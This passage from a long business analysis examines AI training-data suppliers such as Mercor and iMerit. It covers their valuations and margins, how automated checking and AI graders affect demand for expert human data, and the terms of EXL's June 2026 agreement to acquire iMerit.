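| Mercor | $10 billion (October 2025) | $760 million, annualised (end of 2025) | About 13 |
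| Mercor | $20 billion (November 2026) | $3 billion, annualised (October 2026) | About 7 |
| Chinese competitor | $1 billion (September 2026) | $30 million in orders | About 33 |

These ratios are rough and not strictly comparable. Meta was paying partly for Wang, and Surge's valuations are those it sought or discussed. Using annualised revenue also makes the ratio lower for a fast-growing company. If Mercor's first-half revenue is doubled instead, its latest ratio rises from 7 to about 16. Even so, all six ratios are well above the roughly three times revenue that EXL paid upfront for iMerit.

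Mercor's valuation doubled in about a year while its annualised revenue roughly quadrupled, so investors were paying about half as much for each dollar of revenue. They may have expected growth to slow, and they had also seen how Mercor earns its money and who its customers are.

### Few customers and expensive experts

Companies that build foundation models accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $560 million. All other customers brought in about $55 million. Mercor's leading customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scale was less dependent on any one lab in 2024, though Google supplied about 17% of its revenue.

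A customer of that size can leave quickly. Two sources in the Ada Derana article said that Google could move its work fast because of how labelling contracts are structured. Buying in batches makes this easier, because a lab that orders a few weeks' worth of rankings at a time can place the next order elsewhere. By then, the supplier has already paid to recruit and test the experts.

Meta, a large customer of Mercor, suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described Meta as a lost customer in July. Mercor's annualised revenue nevertheless more than doubled between December and June because orders from other labs grew fast enough to cover the gap. Other orders may not make up for such a loss in a year when all the labs cut back together. Meta had been buying from Mercor even though it also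 owned nearly half of Scale, another supplier.

Paying experts is the main cost. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the financial documents, is the fullest public account of Mercor's margins. It reports that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

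Suppose a lab pays $150 for an hour of a physician's time and the physician receives $100. The supplier keeps $50, a gross margin of 33%, to pay for recruiters, software, offices and security. If a competitor offers the physician $110 and the supplier matches it without raising its price, the margin falls to 27%. A 10% pay rise would undo all of Mercor's margin improvement since 2025. Contractors can usually join several networks at once, so such offers are easy to make and to accept. Mercor claims to have more than five million experts in its network, but far fewer are qualified for any one difficult job.

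These margins also affect valuations. At a 33% margin, $3 billion of annualised revenue leaves about $1 billion of gross profit, and investors valued Mercor at around 20 times that. A supplier with a 50% margin could justify a higher multiple of sales because it would need less revenue to earn the same gross profit.

Innodata, a listed American data company, is closer to that. It reported an adjusted gross margin of 49% for the second quarter of 2026, with revenue up 58% on a year earlier (Innodata, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $95.6 million, up 53%, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Präzisionsdaten für die Robotik! Innodatas Sprung in die physische Intelligenz!* (2026). The adjusted margin leaves out some costs, so the comparison with Mercor is loose. It still suggests that high hourly rates don't guarantee high margins, since an expert who can charge $200 an hour can also keep most of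 what the client pays.

In simple annotation work, workers have little bargaining power, but vendors don't have much either, because many other firms can do the job and software can do part of it. One annotation by a specialist could sell for as much as $100 in 2025, while a box drawn around a car sells for very little. In 2019 iMerit paid its annotators a far smaller share of revenue than Mercor pays its contractors, but much of the difference went to offices, managers and checking the work. Its Indian unit's profit margin was still only about 8% in 2025.

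Labs can also hire annotators themselves instead of using a supplier. Mercor's chief executive said in 2025 that many labs wanted to do this to keep their data secure. A lab that did so would still pay for human judgment, but a company like iMerit would earn nothing from it.

### Whether models can do the work themselves

The larger risk to this market is that AI developers may need less human-made data. Models already commonly write training data, grade answers, and learn from rewards that a computer can check.

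*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, is the best-known case for doing without human examples. To make a model called R1-Zero, the lab took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran its code against tests. No one wrote out reasoning or ranked answers. The training raised the model's single-try score on a demanding American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common answer from many tries raised it to 86.7%.

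The method works by comparison. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

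When all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Automatic checking therefore creates demand for problems that the current model solves some of the time, and people have to keep finding harder ones as models improve. The client's model always failed iMerit's mathematics problems, so they would have been useless for this kind of training at first, though the lab could still train the model on the corrected steps.

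DeepSeek also relied on people. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the version it released, DeepSeek began with thousands of worked examples, some of which human annotators had tidied, and later added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks whose answers have no simple check. DeepSeek had also trained the original model on an enormous amount of human text. As Yuan and colleagues found with their "Miracle Steps", a correct final answer can hide bad reasoning.

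Medicine, law and most office work lack such checks, so developers turn to AI graders. OpenAI tested one in *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025). Physicians judged whether models' answers in medical conversations met particular criteria, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with those of its model GPT-4.1 on the same answers. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 out of 1 on the F1 measure, which penalises both missed and wrongly awarded criteria, averaged over the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The physicians often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the test's seven themes.

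On that evidence, there is little reason to pay physicians to apply a clear criterion to thousands of answers. But physicians wrote the criteria, and other physicians made the judgments that showed the grader could be trusted. The study provides little evidence about whether a model could have decided what a good answer should contain.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Scale, addresses that question more directly. They had strong models write a rubric for each training prompt, then trained a small model on the rubric scores. On a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, their best method did up to 28% better, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark that a model gave each answer. The strong models wrote usable rubrics when given reference answers, but rubrics written without them gave worse results. Scale sells expert answers and has an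 interest in that finding, but the method also reduces the expert time each prompt needs.

In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers judged documents better by comparing them than by filling in rubrics, so even a machine that applies a rubric perfectly may miss what an expert would notice. Together, these experiments suggest that models first take over the repetitive work of applying a standard, writing variations, and checking answers that are plainly right or wrong. Setting the standard in a new field is harder to hand over, though none of the experiments shows that it will stay that way. A model that needs one expert answer instead of twenty would still threaten suppliers' business.

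So far labs have spent what they saved on more human work, or on different kinds of it. Scale, Surge and Mercor together had revenue of roughly $2 billion in 2024 and about $2.75 billion in 2025, if Moreau's figure for Surge is right. Mercor's revenue grew much faster than Scale's, but Scale and Surge grew too, so Mercor was not simply taking their customers. Growth sped up in 2026, when automatic checking and AI graders were already well known. If these tools simply replaced people, suppliers' sales should have begun to fall.

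Revenue is still an imperfect measure of demand for human work. Scale's revenue includes sales of software to companies and the Pentagon. Some of the increase comes from higher hourly pay rather than more hours worked, and much of it comes from a few labs with very large budgets. A boom in AI investment could raise spending on human data even if each model required less of it.

Data suppliers are preparing for a shift towards reinforcement learning environments, where AI agents practise tasks. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Scale is also investing in these environments. In one, an agent might have to reconcile a set of invoices, and a program would check whether the accounts balance at the end. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. People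 still have to decide which tasks matter and what counts as finishing one, but an environment can be run repeatedly without paying anyone to judge each attempt.

Mercor also plans to rely less on the labs. Foody argues that ordinary companies will adapt open models to their own work and will need tests based on their own procedures, which no public data describes. Mercor has told investors that these companies and AI start-ups will bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share will fall below a third by 2030. It expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. These are forecasts from a company raising money, and it would be starting from a base of 9%. Its fundraising material already lists Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the financial software company Ramp as customers.

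## Why EXL wanted iMerit: from outsourcing to AI services

Mercor built its business on AI labs and now wants ordinary companies as clients. EXL had worked for insurers, banks and healthcare companies for more than two decades, and the labs were a new kind of client for it. In an interview for *Exl sees iMerit as gateway to foundation model training* (Das, 2026), EXL's chairman and chief executive, Rohit Kapoor, called iMerit the company's "first foray" into acquiring the ability to train foundation models.

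### From claims processing to data and AI

EXL began in 1999 as an outsourcing company that did routine work for large firms, much of it from India and the Philippines. An insurer might hand over its claims, and EXL's staff would check each one against the policy, ask for missing documents and prepare the payment. Clients saved money because wages were lower in those countries, and iMerit later built its annotation business on the same difference in wages.

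EXL bought other companies to widen its range of work. BamSEC's *ExlService Holdings Inc* lists merger agreements for Inductis, an analytics consultancy, in 2006 and SCIOinspire, a healthcare analytics company, in 2018. The purchases of Clairvoyant, a data engineering firm, in 2021 and ITI Data, a data management specialist, in 2024 did more to prepare EXL for iMerit. Before a bank can use an AI model on its records, someone has to gather them from separate systems, reconcile their formats and control who can see them. EXL's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) names the buyer of iMerit as a subsidiary called Clairvoyant AI, Inc.

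In early 2025 EXL folded its separate analytics division into units that each serve one group of industries, and began to split its revenue into "data and AI-led" work and "digital operations". EXL's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes the whole business as a data and AI company. In spring 2026, Barchart's *ExlService Investor Day Spotlights AI Push, Double-Digit Growth Goals* (2026) still introduced EXL as an "operations management and analytics company".

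At that investor day, held in New York on 13 May 2026, EXL's executives said that data and AI-led revenue had risen from 38% of the total in 2020 to 55% in 2025. Kapoor argued that companies get little from AI without organised data, business context, fine-tuning and monitoring. EXL expected its own staff to do less routine processing and more supervision, including reinforcement learning for AI models, according to Quartr's *Exlservice (EXLS) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026). The company also planned to balance its spending between acquisitions and share buybacks, after several years of favouring buybacks. Less than six weeks later, it signed the agreement to buy iMerit.

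### How revenue moves between EXL's two categories

EXL's term "data and AI-led" covers much more than AI. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, EXL (2026) applies the term to data management, analytics, AI services and payment integrity (finding claims that a health insurer has paid wrongly), as well as to outsourced operations in which it has embedded data and AI. Kapoor said in July that standalone AI services and solutions were still "a very small portion of our overall revenue".

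The broader category has grown quickly, and digital operations has stopped growing.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Data and AI-led share | Data and AI-led growth | Digital operations growth | Total operations growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $529.6 million | 12.2% | 56% | 18% | 5% to 6% (calculated) | Not yet reported |
| Q4 2025 | $542.6 million | 12.7% | 57% | 21% | 4% | 11% |
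| Q1 2026 | $570.4 million | 13.8% | 60% | 28% | −2% | 10% |
| Q2 2026 | $594.8 million | 15.6% | 61% | 30% | −1.5% | 10% |

EXL (2026) said on its call with analysts on 29 July 2026 that the decline in digital operations was "by design". When EXL adds AI to a process it already runs for a client, it moves the revenue from that contract into the data and AI-led category. That category then grows and digital operations shrinks, even if the client pays the same amount as before.

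Suppose an insurer pays EXL $3 million a year for 100 people to process claims, at $30,000 each. EXL adds AI, and 60 people can now do the work. If the insurer still paid by the head, EXL's revenue would fall to $1.8 million. Instead, EXL charges a fixed price of $2.4 million for the finished work. The insurer saves $600,000 and EXL may well earn a better margin, but its revenue from this client drops by 20%. In EXL's accounts, digital operations revenue falls by $3 million and data and AI-led revenue rises by $2.4 million, so the second category grows even though total revenue shrinks.

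For this reason, EXL began publishing a combined figure, called total operations, with its fourth-quarter results in February 2026. It adds digital operations to the operations that have moved across, so transfers between the two don't affect it. By this measure, the outsourcing business was still growing, but more slowly. Total operations revenue rose 14% in 2025 and 10% in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

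By a rough calculation, EXL's data and AI-led revenue grew 23% in the second quarter excluding AI-led operations, compared with 30% including them. An analyst at JP Morgan put AI-led operations at about 15% of EXL's total revenue, or $89 million. Adding $232 million of digital operations gives a total of about $321 million for operations, and growth of 10% implies about $292 million a year earlier. Digital operations were $236 million of that, which leaves $56 million for AI-led operations. Subtracting AI-led operations from data and AI-led revenue in both periods leaves about $222 million a year earlier and $273 million in the second quarter.

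So roughly seven points of the 30% came from operations work, some of it new and some of it transferred. The remaining 23% is still fast growth, but it is close to the 21% a year that EXL's finance chief, Maurizio Nicolelli, said at the investor day the same kind of work had averaged since 2020. Total revenue is a more reliable measure of whether EXL's growth is speeding up, because transfers don't change it. Total revenue growth rose by about three and a half points over the four quarters, while the headline growth rate for data and AI-led revenue rose by twelve points.

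### What worried investors

On 2 June 2026, three weeks before the deal, EXL's share price was $29.68 and the company was worth about $4.5 billion. A year earlier, the shares held by outside investors alone had been worth $6.9 billion. EXL then had about 163 million shares in total, so each must have been worth at least $42. The price had fallen by 30% or more while revenue and adjusted earnings per share (profit per share, excluding items such as stock compensation) grew at double-digit rates. Investors were paying only about 13 times the adjusted earnings per share that EXL then forecast for 2026.

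Analysts' questions in late April suggest that one reason for the fall in EXL's share price may have been concern that AI would reduce its prices and revenue. In EXL's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), David Koning of Baird asked whether clients were pressing for lower prices to show their boards some savings from AI. Surinder Thind of Jefferies noted that digital operations had recently grown at high single-digit rates, and asked whether it would shrink further as models improved and whether all the lost revenue was reappearing in the other category. The concern went beyond EXL. William Blair, an investment bank that covers technology services, also identified pricing as a question of particular interest to investors as AI spreads.

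Kapoor replied that clients wanted lower prices as part of a redesign of the work, and that they then handed over more of it. He told Das that IT services companies are more exposed than EXL because AI cuts the time needed to write software, which is a large part of what they sell.

The best evidence for his view is EXL's net revenue retention, which compares what existing clients pay now with what the same clients paid a year earlier. It was above 1.1 in 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026, so clients as a group were spending over 10% more. One British retailer cut some manual work after adopting EXL's software for call-centre staff, but EXL's revenue from the retailer rose by 20% because EXL took on other tasks. EXL also grew more than twice as fast as its competitors in the first quarter, by its own comparison. Its headcount rose by about 11% over the year to March, while revenue grew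 by 14%, which suggests that AI was not replacing its staff.

Other signs were weaker. In its second-quarter filing, EXL reported that gross margin in its banking and diversified industries segment fell from 37.8% to 34.8%, which it blamed on lower volumes from certain existing clients. Net income fell by 2%, even though adjusted earnings per share rose by 22%. The two differ partly because the adjusted figure leaves out stock compensation, which grew by half, and partly because buybacks spread profit over about 7% fewer shares than a year earlier. When an analyst asked in April whether retention could stay above one after EXL had finished installing AI and only had to maintain it, Kapoor said, "We will have to see how that progresses."

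EXL spent $179 million buying back its own shares in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the upfront payment for iMerit. Buybacks can support earnings per share, but they don't show that an outsourcing company has a future in AI, which an acquisition might do.

### AI labs as clients

EXL's most immediate gain was iMerit's customers. Kapoor described the companies that build foundation models as "a new and strategically important client segment". He told analysts in July that EXL would put these customers in its diversified industries category, along with most of iMerit's revenue. He added that iMerit also did a fair amount of work in healthcare.

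EXL already had partnerships with some AI labs to help companies use their models. In its second-quarter results, EXL (2026) announced that it had become an OpenAI services partner and joined Anthropic's partner network. Labs pay iMerit, by contrast, to help make models. EXL would have struggled to build that kind of relationship alone, because labs test a supplier's experts and methods on small jobs before they trust it with large ones.

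The labs have large budgets, as Mercor's growth shows, but they can move their orders elsewhere within weeks. EXL can absorb such a loss more easily than iMerit could on its own. No single client accounted for more than 10% of EXL's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the ten largest together accounted for 34%. If iMerit lost half its business, EXL's total revenue would fall by little more than 1%, but EXL would lose much of its reason for buying iMerit.

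The benefit to iMerit's lab customers is less clear. EXL employs people who know how insurers settle claims and how banks collect debts, and a lab that wants its model to do such work needs scoring guides from people like them. That could become a real advantage. But in its announcement, EXL says much more about bringing iMerit's skills to its corporate clients than about offering its own specialists to labs.

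Kapoor's own forecast also raises a doubt about timing. He told analysts that most AI spending over the previous year had gone to infrastructure and then to models, with very little going to applications and to putting AI into companies. He expects that to change, which would benefit EXL's existing business. If he is right, EXL bought a supplier to the model builders just as their share of spending was about to fall. Total spending could grow enough for both businesses to prosper, but the forecast gives EXL more reason to expect growth from its existing clients than from the model builders.

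### Training and testing models for insurers, banks and hospitals

EXL's main argument for the deal is that iMerit would help it serve companies disappointed with the AI they have bought. Kapoor told Das that these companies "don't get the returns from it" because the model does not understand their context, and that iMerit would let EXL evaluate, fine-tune and improve models for them.

A health insurer might want a model to read medical records and recommend whether to approve a treatment. A general model can summarise the records well but still misapply the insurer's rules, such as how many weeks of physiotherapy a patient must try before surgery. With iMerit's methods, nurses and physicians would write a rubric for a good recommendation, score a sample of the model's answers against it and correct the failures. Engineers would fine-tune the model on the corrections and test it on a separate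 set of cases. The insurer would rerun the test whenever it changed its rules or updated the model.

The last step, testing, could be the most valuable to EXL. Kapoor said in April that models drift over time and need new context, so clients have to maintain them after installation. Testing could therefore bring in regular fees, as claims processing does. More than three-quarters of EXL's revenue already comes from contracts of a year or longer.

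EXL's annual report for 2025 lists reinforcement learning among its capabilities, and the company had already built a language model for insurance that extracts data from claims, answers questions about them and flags anomalies. At the investor day, EXL claimed a 94% success rate in deploying AI. With that record, it would seem to need iMerit less than Kapoor's account suggests, unless its clients define success more strictly than it does. iMerit mostly adds scale and equipment, through its Ango software and the Scholars whom EXL can call on when its own staff lack the right training. Kapoor told Das that EXL was struggling to find enough skilled people to meet demand for its data and AI work, so iMerit's working system for recruiting specialists had an obvious appeal.

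Hospitals and health insurers look like the easiest customers to start with. iMerit already works in medicine, and healthcare was EXL's fastest-growing segment in the second quarter, with revenue up 22%. Insurers and banks are harder to persuade, because a claims manager who is used to paying for processed claims has to find a budget for rubrics and test cases. Even Mercor, with far more money and experts, earned only about 9% of its revenue from customers other than AI labs in early 2026.

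EXL's record of selling new services to existing clients is mixed. It persuaded one of the world's 20 largest insurers, an outsourcing client for ten years, to let it build data systems for underwriting and claims. But Kapoor admitted in July that EXL had "not been able to do a good job" of selling to its American clients' overseas businesses. Its competitors Genpact, Cognizant and WNS are also moving further into AI services, according to an article on Webull.

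### Smaller models for each client

EXL also expects companies to rely less on the largest general models. It wants to build small language models tuned to each client's data and procedures. A small model has far fewer adjustable numbers than a lab's best model and can do fewer things, but it costs less to run and can fit on the client's own computers. That matters to a bank or hospital that would rather not send its records elsewhere. Kapoor cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that open-source models will support more than half of companies' uses of generative AI by 2028, up from less than 10% in 2026.

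Whether a small model saves money depends on how much a client uses it. Suppose an insurer runs a million claim files a year through a model, at 20,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in all. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a large model costs $100,000 a year. A small one at 50 cents costs $10,000, saving $90,000 a year. To train the small model, the insurer buys 5,000 expert examples. If each takes 15 minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, they cost $125,000, which the insurer recovers in about 17 months. With ten million files a year, that would take less than two months.

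The real costs would be higher, since the insurer must also test, host and update the model. A new general model might outperform the small one before the small one has paid for itself. Large insurers and banks have enough volume to justify the expense for a few of their biggest processes. For most of the roughly 2,000 different processes that EXL runs, accuracy or privacy would have to justify it instead. Kapoor made a similar point about EXL's operations in general, saying that AI can only be added where the economics justify it.

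This plan is in tension with EXL's wish to serve AI labs. Labs earn money when companies use their large models, and an insurer that switches to a small open-source model pays them less. EXL also says it can cut a client's token use by as much as 80%. A lab could therefore be paying iMerit to improve its model while iMerit's owner helps insurers use that model less. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently don't object to partners that work with several suppliers, and the sums are small by their standards. But as EXL's small models improve, they compete more with the products of iMerit's largest customers.

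### Robotics and vehicles

In its announcement, EXL also presented the deal as a way into robotics, self-driving vehicles and other machines that operate in the physical world. iMerit has long labelled images, video and lidar for such systems. EXL had little of this work, and Kapoor told Das that he was looking for "visual computing capabilities" and people who could handle several types of data at once.

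Here EXL has bought a business to which it can add little. A carmaker that needs 3D boxes drawn around distant trucks has no obvious use for an expert in life insurance. iMerit has more to offer EXL, whose services for insurers include property surveys, claims and underwriting support. People who can label damage in photographs could help train a model that assesses a dented car or a leaking roof.

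EXL has not said how much iMerit earns from vehicles and robotics. When an analyst asked in July where iMerit's revenue came from, Kapoor named AI labs and healthcare but not vehicles or robotics. Quartr's *Exlservice (EXLS) M&A announcement summary* (2026) attributes iMerit's recent growth to generative AI. On that evidence, vehicles and robotics were a secondary reason for the purchase.

### The promise of "early insight"

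EXL said in the announcement that both it and its clients would gain "early insight" into how labs train and improve their models. This benefit is harder to reconcile with iMerit's duties to its own clients than the others EXL promised. Radha Basu, iMerit's founder, said in the same announcement that the two companies could take insights from their work with "AI innovators" to other businesses.

Labs protect this kind of information, and iMerit's case studies do not name them. iMerit's contracts are private, but if they are typical, they forbid it to disclose what it learns about a client's products and plans or to use it for anyone else, and they give the client ownership of the finished data. They probably still let iMerit use the general skills its staff gain on the job for other clients.

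| What iMerit might learn | Example | Could EXL use it for an insurer? |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an unreleased model | Which mathematics problems defeat it | Almost certainly not |
| A lab's plans | A large order for tasks in one branch of medicine | Not if it reveals the lab or the project |
| The finished data | Physicians' corrections that a lab has paid for | Not without the lab's permission |
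| Trends across many clients | A general move from rankings to rubrics | Probably, if no client can be identified |
| Working methods | How to test a physician or settle disputes between graders | Usually yes |

The information in the first three rows would give EXL's clients a head start, but it is also what a lab would most want to keep secret. The trends and methods in the last two rows are easier to share but less exclusive, since researchers publish papers on RLHF and rubrics. Still, a team that has run a hundred rubric projects will have learned things from practice that clients can't get from a paper, such as which instructions confuse graders and how many experts a job needs. An insurer starting its first project would benefit from that experience without learning any lab's secrets. This is a sensible reading of EXL's promise, though "experience" would describe it better than "early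 insight".

EXL did not explain in the announcement how it would keep labs' information separate from its work for other clients, and the subject did not come up on its July earnings call. It could use familiar measures such as separate teams, restricted access to project files and a ban on staff moving directly between a lab's project and a competing one. These measures would also limit what EXL's other clients could learn.

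The wording is a commercial risk even if EXL never misuses anything. Google and others pulled back from Scale AI because they feared what Meta, its new part-owner, might learn. EXL is a much less threatening owner than Meta, but it has said publicly that it expects to learn from iMerit's work with labs and pass on some of the benefit. A lab's lawyers could reasonably ask what that means before the lab signs its next contract.

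### The size of a "transformational pivot"

Kapoor described the purchase on the July call as "a transformational pivot" for EXL. iMerit had revenue of $59 million in the year to March 2026, according to Quartr, or about 3% of the $2.09 billion that EXL (2026) reported for 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from EXL's existing business was $80 million higher than a year earlier, an increase larger than iMerit's revenue for the full year.

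EXL's forecasts at the time did not suggest this would change quickly. It expected iMerit to contribute $28 million to $32 million in the last five months of 2026, an annual rate of $67 million to $77 million. That would be growth of 14% to 30% from the $59 million over roughly a year. At the top of that range, iMerit would grow about as fast as EXL's own data and AI-led revenue already was.

Even with sustained growth, iMerit would take a long time to change EXL's mix of business. If iMerit's revenue grew by 30% a year for three years from an annual rate of $72 million, it would reach about $158 million. That would still be under 5% of EXL's revenue if EXL as a whole grew by 12% a year over the same period, from about $2.4 billion to roughly $3.4 billion.

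The purchase could add more to EXL's business than iMerit's own revenue if it helped EXL win or keep much larger contracts. For example, an insurer that pays EXL $20 million a year to run its claims might stay because EXL can also test and improve the AI model that reads them, but EXL would record none of that $20 million as iMerit revenue. This effect is plausible but hard to check from outside, because EXL would need to show which contracts it would have lost without iMerit.

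iMerit would certainly take up managers' time. When David Grossman of Stifel asked in July why EXL's forecast implied slower growth in the second half of the year, Kapoor's reasons included the work of integrating "a major acquisition". Earlier on the same call, soon after he had spoken of a pivot, he described the plan to combine iMerit's skills with EXL's as "a natural extension" of a strategy that EXL had followed for years. EXL had been buying data and analytics companies since 2006, and for a business that added 3% to its revenue, the second description is the more accurate one.

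## The June 2026 agreement: price, payment and conditions

EXL agreed to pay $170 million in cash and up to $140 million more for iMerit, which would add 3% to its revenue. Two days after signing, on 24 June 2026, EXL disclosed the terms in a Form 8-K, which American listed companies file to report important events between their regular accounts. It filed under "other events" rather than the heading for material agreements. It did not attach the contract, so investors can see the outline of the deal but not the targets on which almost half of the maximum price depends.

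### What each side agreed to

EXL's subsidiary Clairvoyant AI bought all of iMerit's equity. Because it bought shares rather than assets, iMerit remained the same legal company, with its contracts, offices and staff in place. That suits a supplier that has spent years persuading labs to approve its experts and methods. But EXL also took on iMerit's debts and any liability for its past conduct. For example, if a Scholar claimed in 2027 that iMerit should have treated her as an employee in 2025, her claim would be against a company that EXL owns.

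EXL signed as guarantor, so the sellers can demand the money from EXL if its subsidiary Clairvoyant AI fails to pay. This protects them because a subsidiary may hold little money of its own, and they have to wait up to two years for part of the price.

The two sides also agreed to adjust the $170 million for iMerit's debt, cash and working capital on the closing day. Working capital is roughly what clients owe a company, plus its other short-term assets, minus the bills it has yet to pay. Suppose iMerit had $6 million in cash, $9 million of debt and $2 million less working capital than the agreed normal level. EXL would pay 170 + 6 − 9 − 2 = $165 million. Without the working capital adjustment, the sellers could have increased iMerit's cash, and therefore the price, by pressing labs to pay early and delaying payments to Scholars. EXL would then have inherited the unpaid bills. The adjustments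 also protect the sellers, who receive more if they leave extra cash in the business.

Part of the price went into escrow, where a third party holds it for a time. EXL can draw on this money if the final working capital figure falls short, or if a problem emerges that the sellers promised to cover. Without the escrow, EXL would have to pursue the founders, option holders and four investors, some of whom might already have passed the proceeds on to their own backers. A single representative acts for all the sellers, so EXL doesn't have to settle disputes with each of them separately.

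iMerit's value lies mostly in its people and its relationships with labs, and both can leave. EXL therefore required certain managers and sellers to sign restrictive covenants and non-solicitation agreements. Such agreements typically bar people from setting up a competitor or luring away staff and clients for a few years. California, where iMerit is based, generally refuses to enforce a ban on competing against an ordinary employee, but it makes an exception for owners who sell their shares in a business. EXL also gave certain employees offer letters. These terms do little to hold the Scholars, who are contractors and can work for several networks at once.

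iMerit's staff had their own interests in the sale. Bar and Bench's *Trilegal, Kelley Drye, Sheppard, AZB & Partners act on $310 million acquisition* reports that the Indian law firm Trilegal advised on how to treat iMerit's outstanding employee share options and on agreements to transfer staff. Some of the sale money may therefore have gone to employees, though neither company has said how much, or how far down the ranks the options reached.

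### The wait before closing

The deal could not close until an antitrust waiting period had expired or the authorities had ended it early. In the United States this period usually lasts 30 days from the date both sides file, and it gives officials time to stop a merger that would hurt customers before the companies combine and become hard to separate. EXL had never trained foundation models for labs, so the two companies had little overlap to concern officials.

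Either side could withdraw if the deal had not closed by 20 September, 90 days after signing, although the agreement allowed some extensions. The deadline protected iMerit from a long period in which labs and staff wondered who would own it. It also protected EXL from having to pay the June price months later, when iMerit might have lost a major client. Either side could also withdraw if the other committed a serious breach and failed to put it right, or if a court permanently blocked the sale. The companies closed the deal 39 days after signing.

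### The price as a multiple of revenue

iMerit's $59 million of revenue for the year to March 2026 is a preliminary, unaudited figure, according to Quartr. If the final one turned out 5% lower, at about $56 million, the ratios below would each rise by about 5%.

| Share of the $140 million paid | Total price | Total divided by $59 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $170 million | About 2.9 |
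| Half (illustration) | $240 million | About 4.1 |
| All | $310 million | About 5.3 |

The middle row is only an illustration. EXL has not published the targets, so outsiders can't tell how likely iMerit is to earn half the money or whether the terms allow a partial payment.

The highest ratio overstates how expensive the deal would be, because EXL pays the full $310 million only if iMerit meets all its targets, and by then iMerit should be larger. EXL's July forecast implies that iMerit's revenue is running at an annual rate of about $72 million. If that grew 30% a year for two years, it would reach roughly $122 million, and the full price would be about 2.5 times revenue. Paying the maximum should be a good result for EXL, provided the growth was profitable.

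Even counting only the upfront payment, EXL was paying more for each dollar of iMerit's revenue than investors were paying for each dollar of EXL's, though far less than they paid for companies such as Mercor. EXL's shares closed at $25.93 on 18 June, the last trading day before the signing, according to Stock Analysis' *ExlService Holdings Stock Forecast* (2026). At that price, its roughly 152 million shares were worth about $3.9 billion, or 1.8 times its revenue for the year to March.

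Many reports gave the $310 million maximum as the price. Mint's *EXL to acquire AI data firm iMerit for $310 million* (2026) did so in its headline and first sentence, and VCCircle wrote of a "$310 million" acquisition. Benzinga's *ExlService To Acquire iMerit, A Provider Of AI Model Training* (2026) listed the two payments separately but put "up to" before the $170 million upfront payment instead of the $140 million that might never be due.

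EXL helped cause the confusion over the price. In the first paragraph of its announcement, it valued the deal at "up to $310 million", but under the transaction details it referred to "the $310 million acquisition", even though only the upfront payment was certain.

### How the earnout divides the risk

An earnout lets a buyer and seller agree on a deal even when they disagree about the company's prospects. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sellers of iMerit would receive either all of the $140 million earnout or none of it, and that EXL puts the chance of payment at 25% while the sellers put it at 75%. EXL then expects to pay 170 + 35 = $205 million on average, and the sellers expect to receive 170 + 105 = $275 million. If those sums are also the most EXL would pay and the least the sellers would accept, no fixed price could satisfy both sides, but the earnout does.

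iMerit's record gave a buyer good reason to want such terms. In 2018 the company aimed for $50 million in revenue within twelve months, and eight years later it had $59 million. Its recent growth came from generative AI, where a few labs can change their orders quickly. The sellers knew more than EXL about which orders were likely to come in, and their willingness to stake so much of the price on future results suggests that they had some confidence in them.

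If the labs cut back, the sellers lose some or all of the later payments, and EXL is left with a business worth less than it paid upfront. If iMerit turned out to be worth only $100 million, EXL would have lost $70 million, compared with $210 million if it had paid the whole $310 million at closing. If iMerit does well, EXL pays more but owns a better business.

iMerit's former investors no longer have a say in its prices or hiring, so a decision by EXL could cost them money. Waiting also makes the payments worth less to them. If EXL paid half of the $140 million after one year and half after two, the payments would be worth about $125 million at closing to a seller who wanted an 8% annual return, even if they were certain.

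Even if EXL pays the full $140 million, the sellers may not receive all of it. EXL describes the sum as "cash incentives and earnouts" without giving the split. Buyers often use incentives to keep managers and key staff, so part of the money may go to people who stay at iMerit rather than to its former shareholders.

### How the targets could distort decisions

According to Quartr, the earnout depends on both revenue and profit. Either measure alone would be easy to abuse. For example, if the sellers received $35 million for iMerit reaching $100 million in revenue in the second year, and nothing if it fell short, managers with $98 million in revenue and a month left could offer a lab $2 million of work that costs $3 million to deliver. EXL would bear the $1 million loss and pay the sellers $35 million.

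A sliding scale is the usual remedy for such a cliff, but it might not be enough here because the contingent payment is so large for a company of iMerit's size. If the same $35 million built up steadily as revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million, the sellers would earn $1.75 million for each extra $1 million of revenue, so the loss-making job would still bring them $3.5 million.

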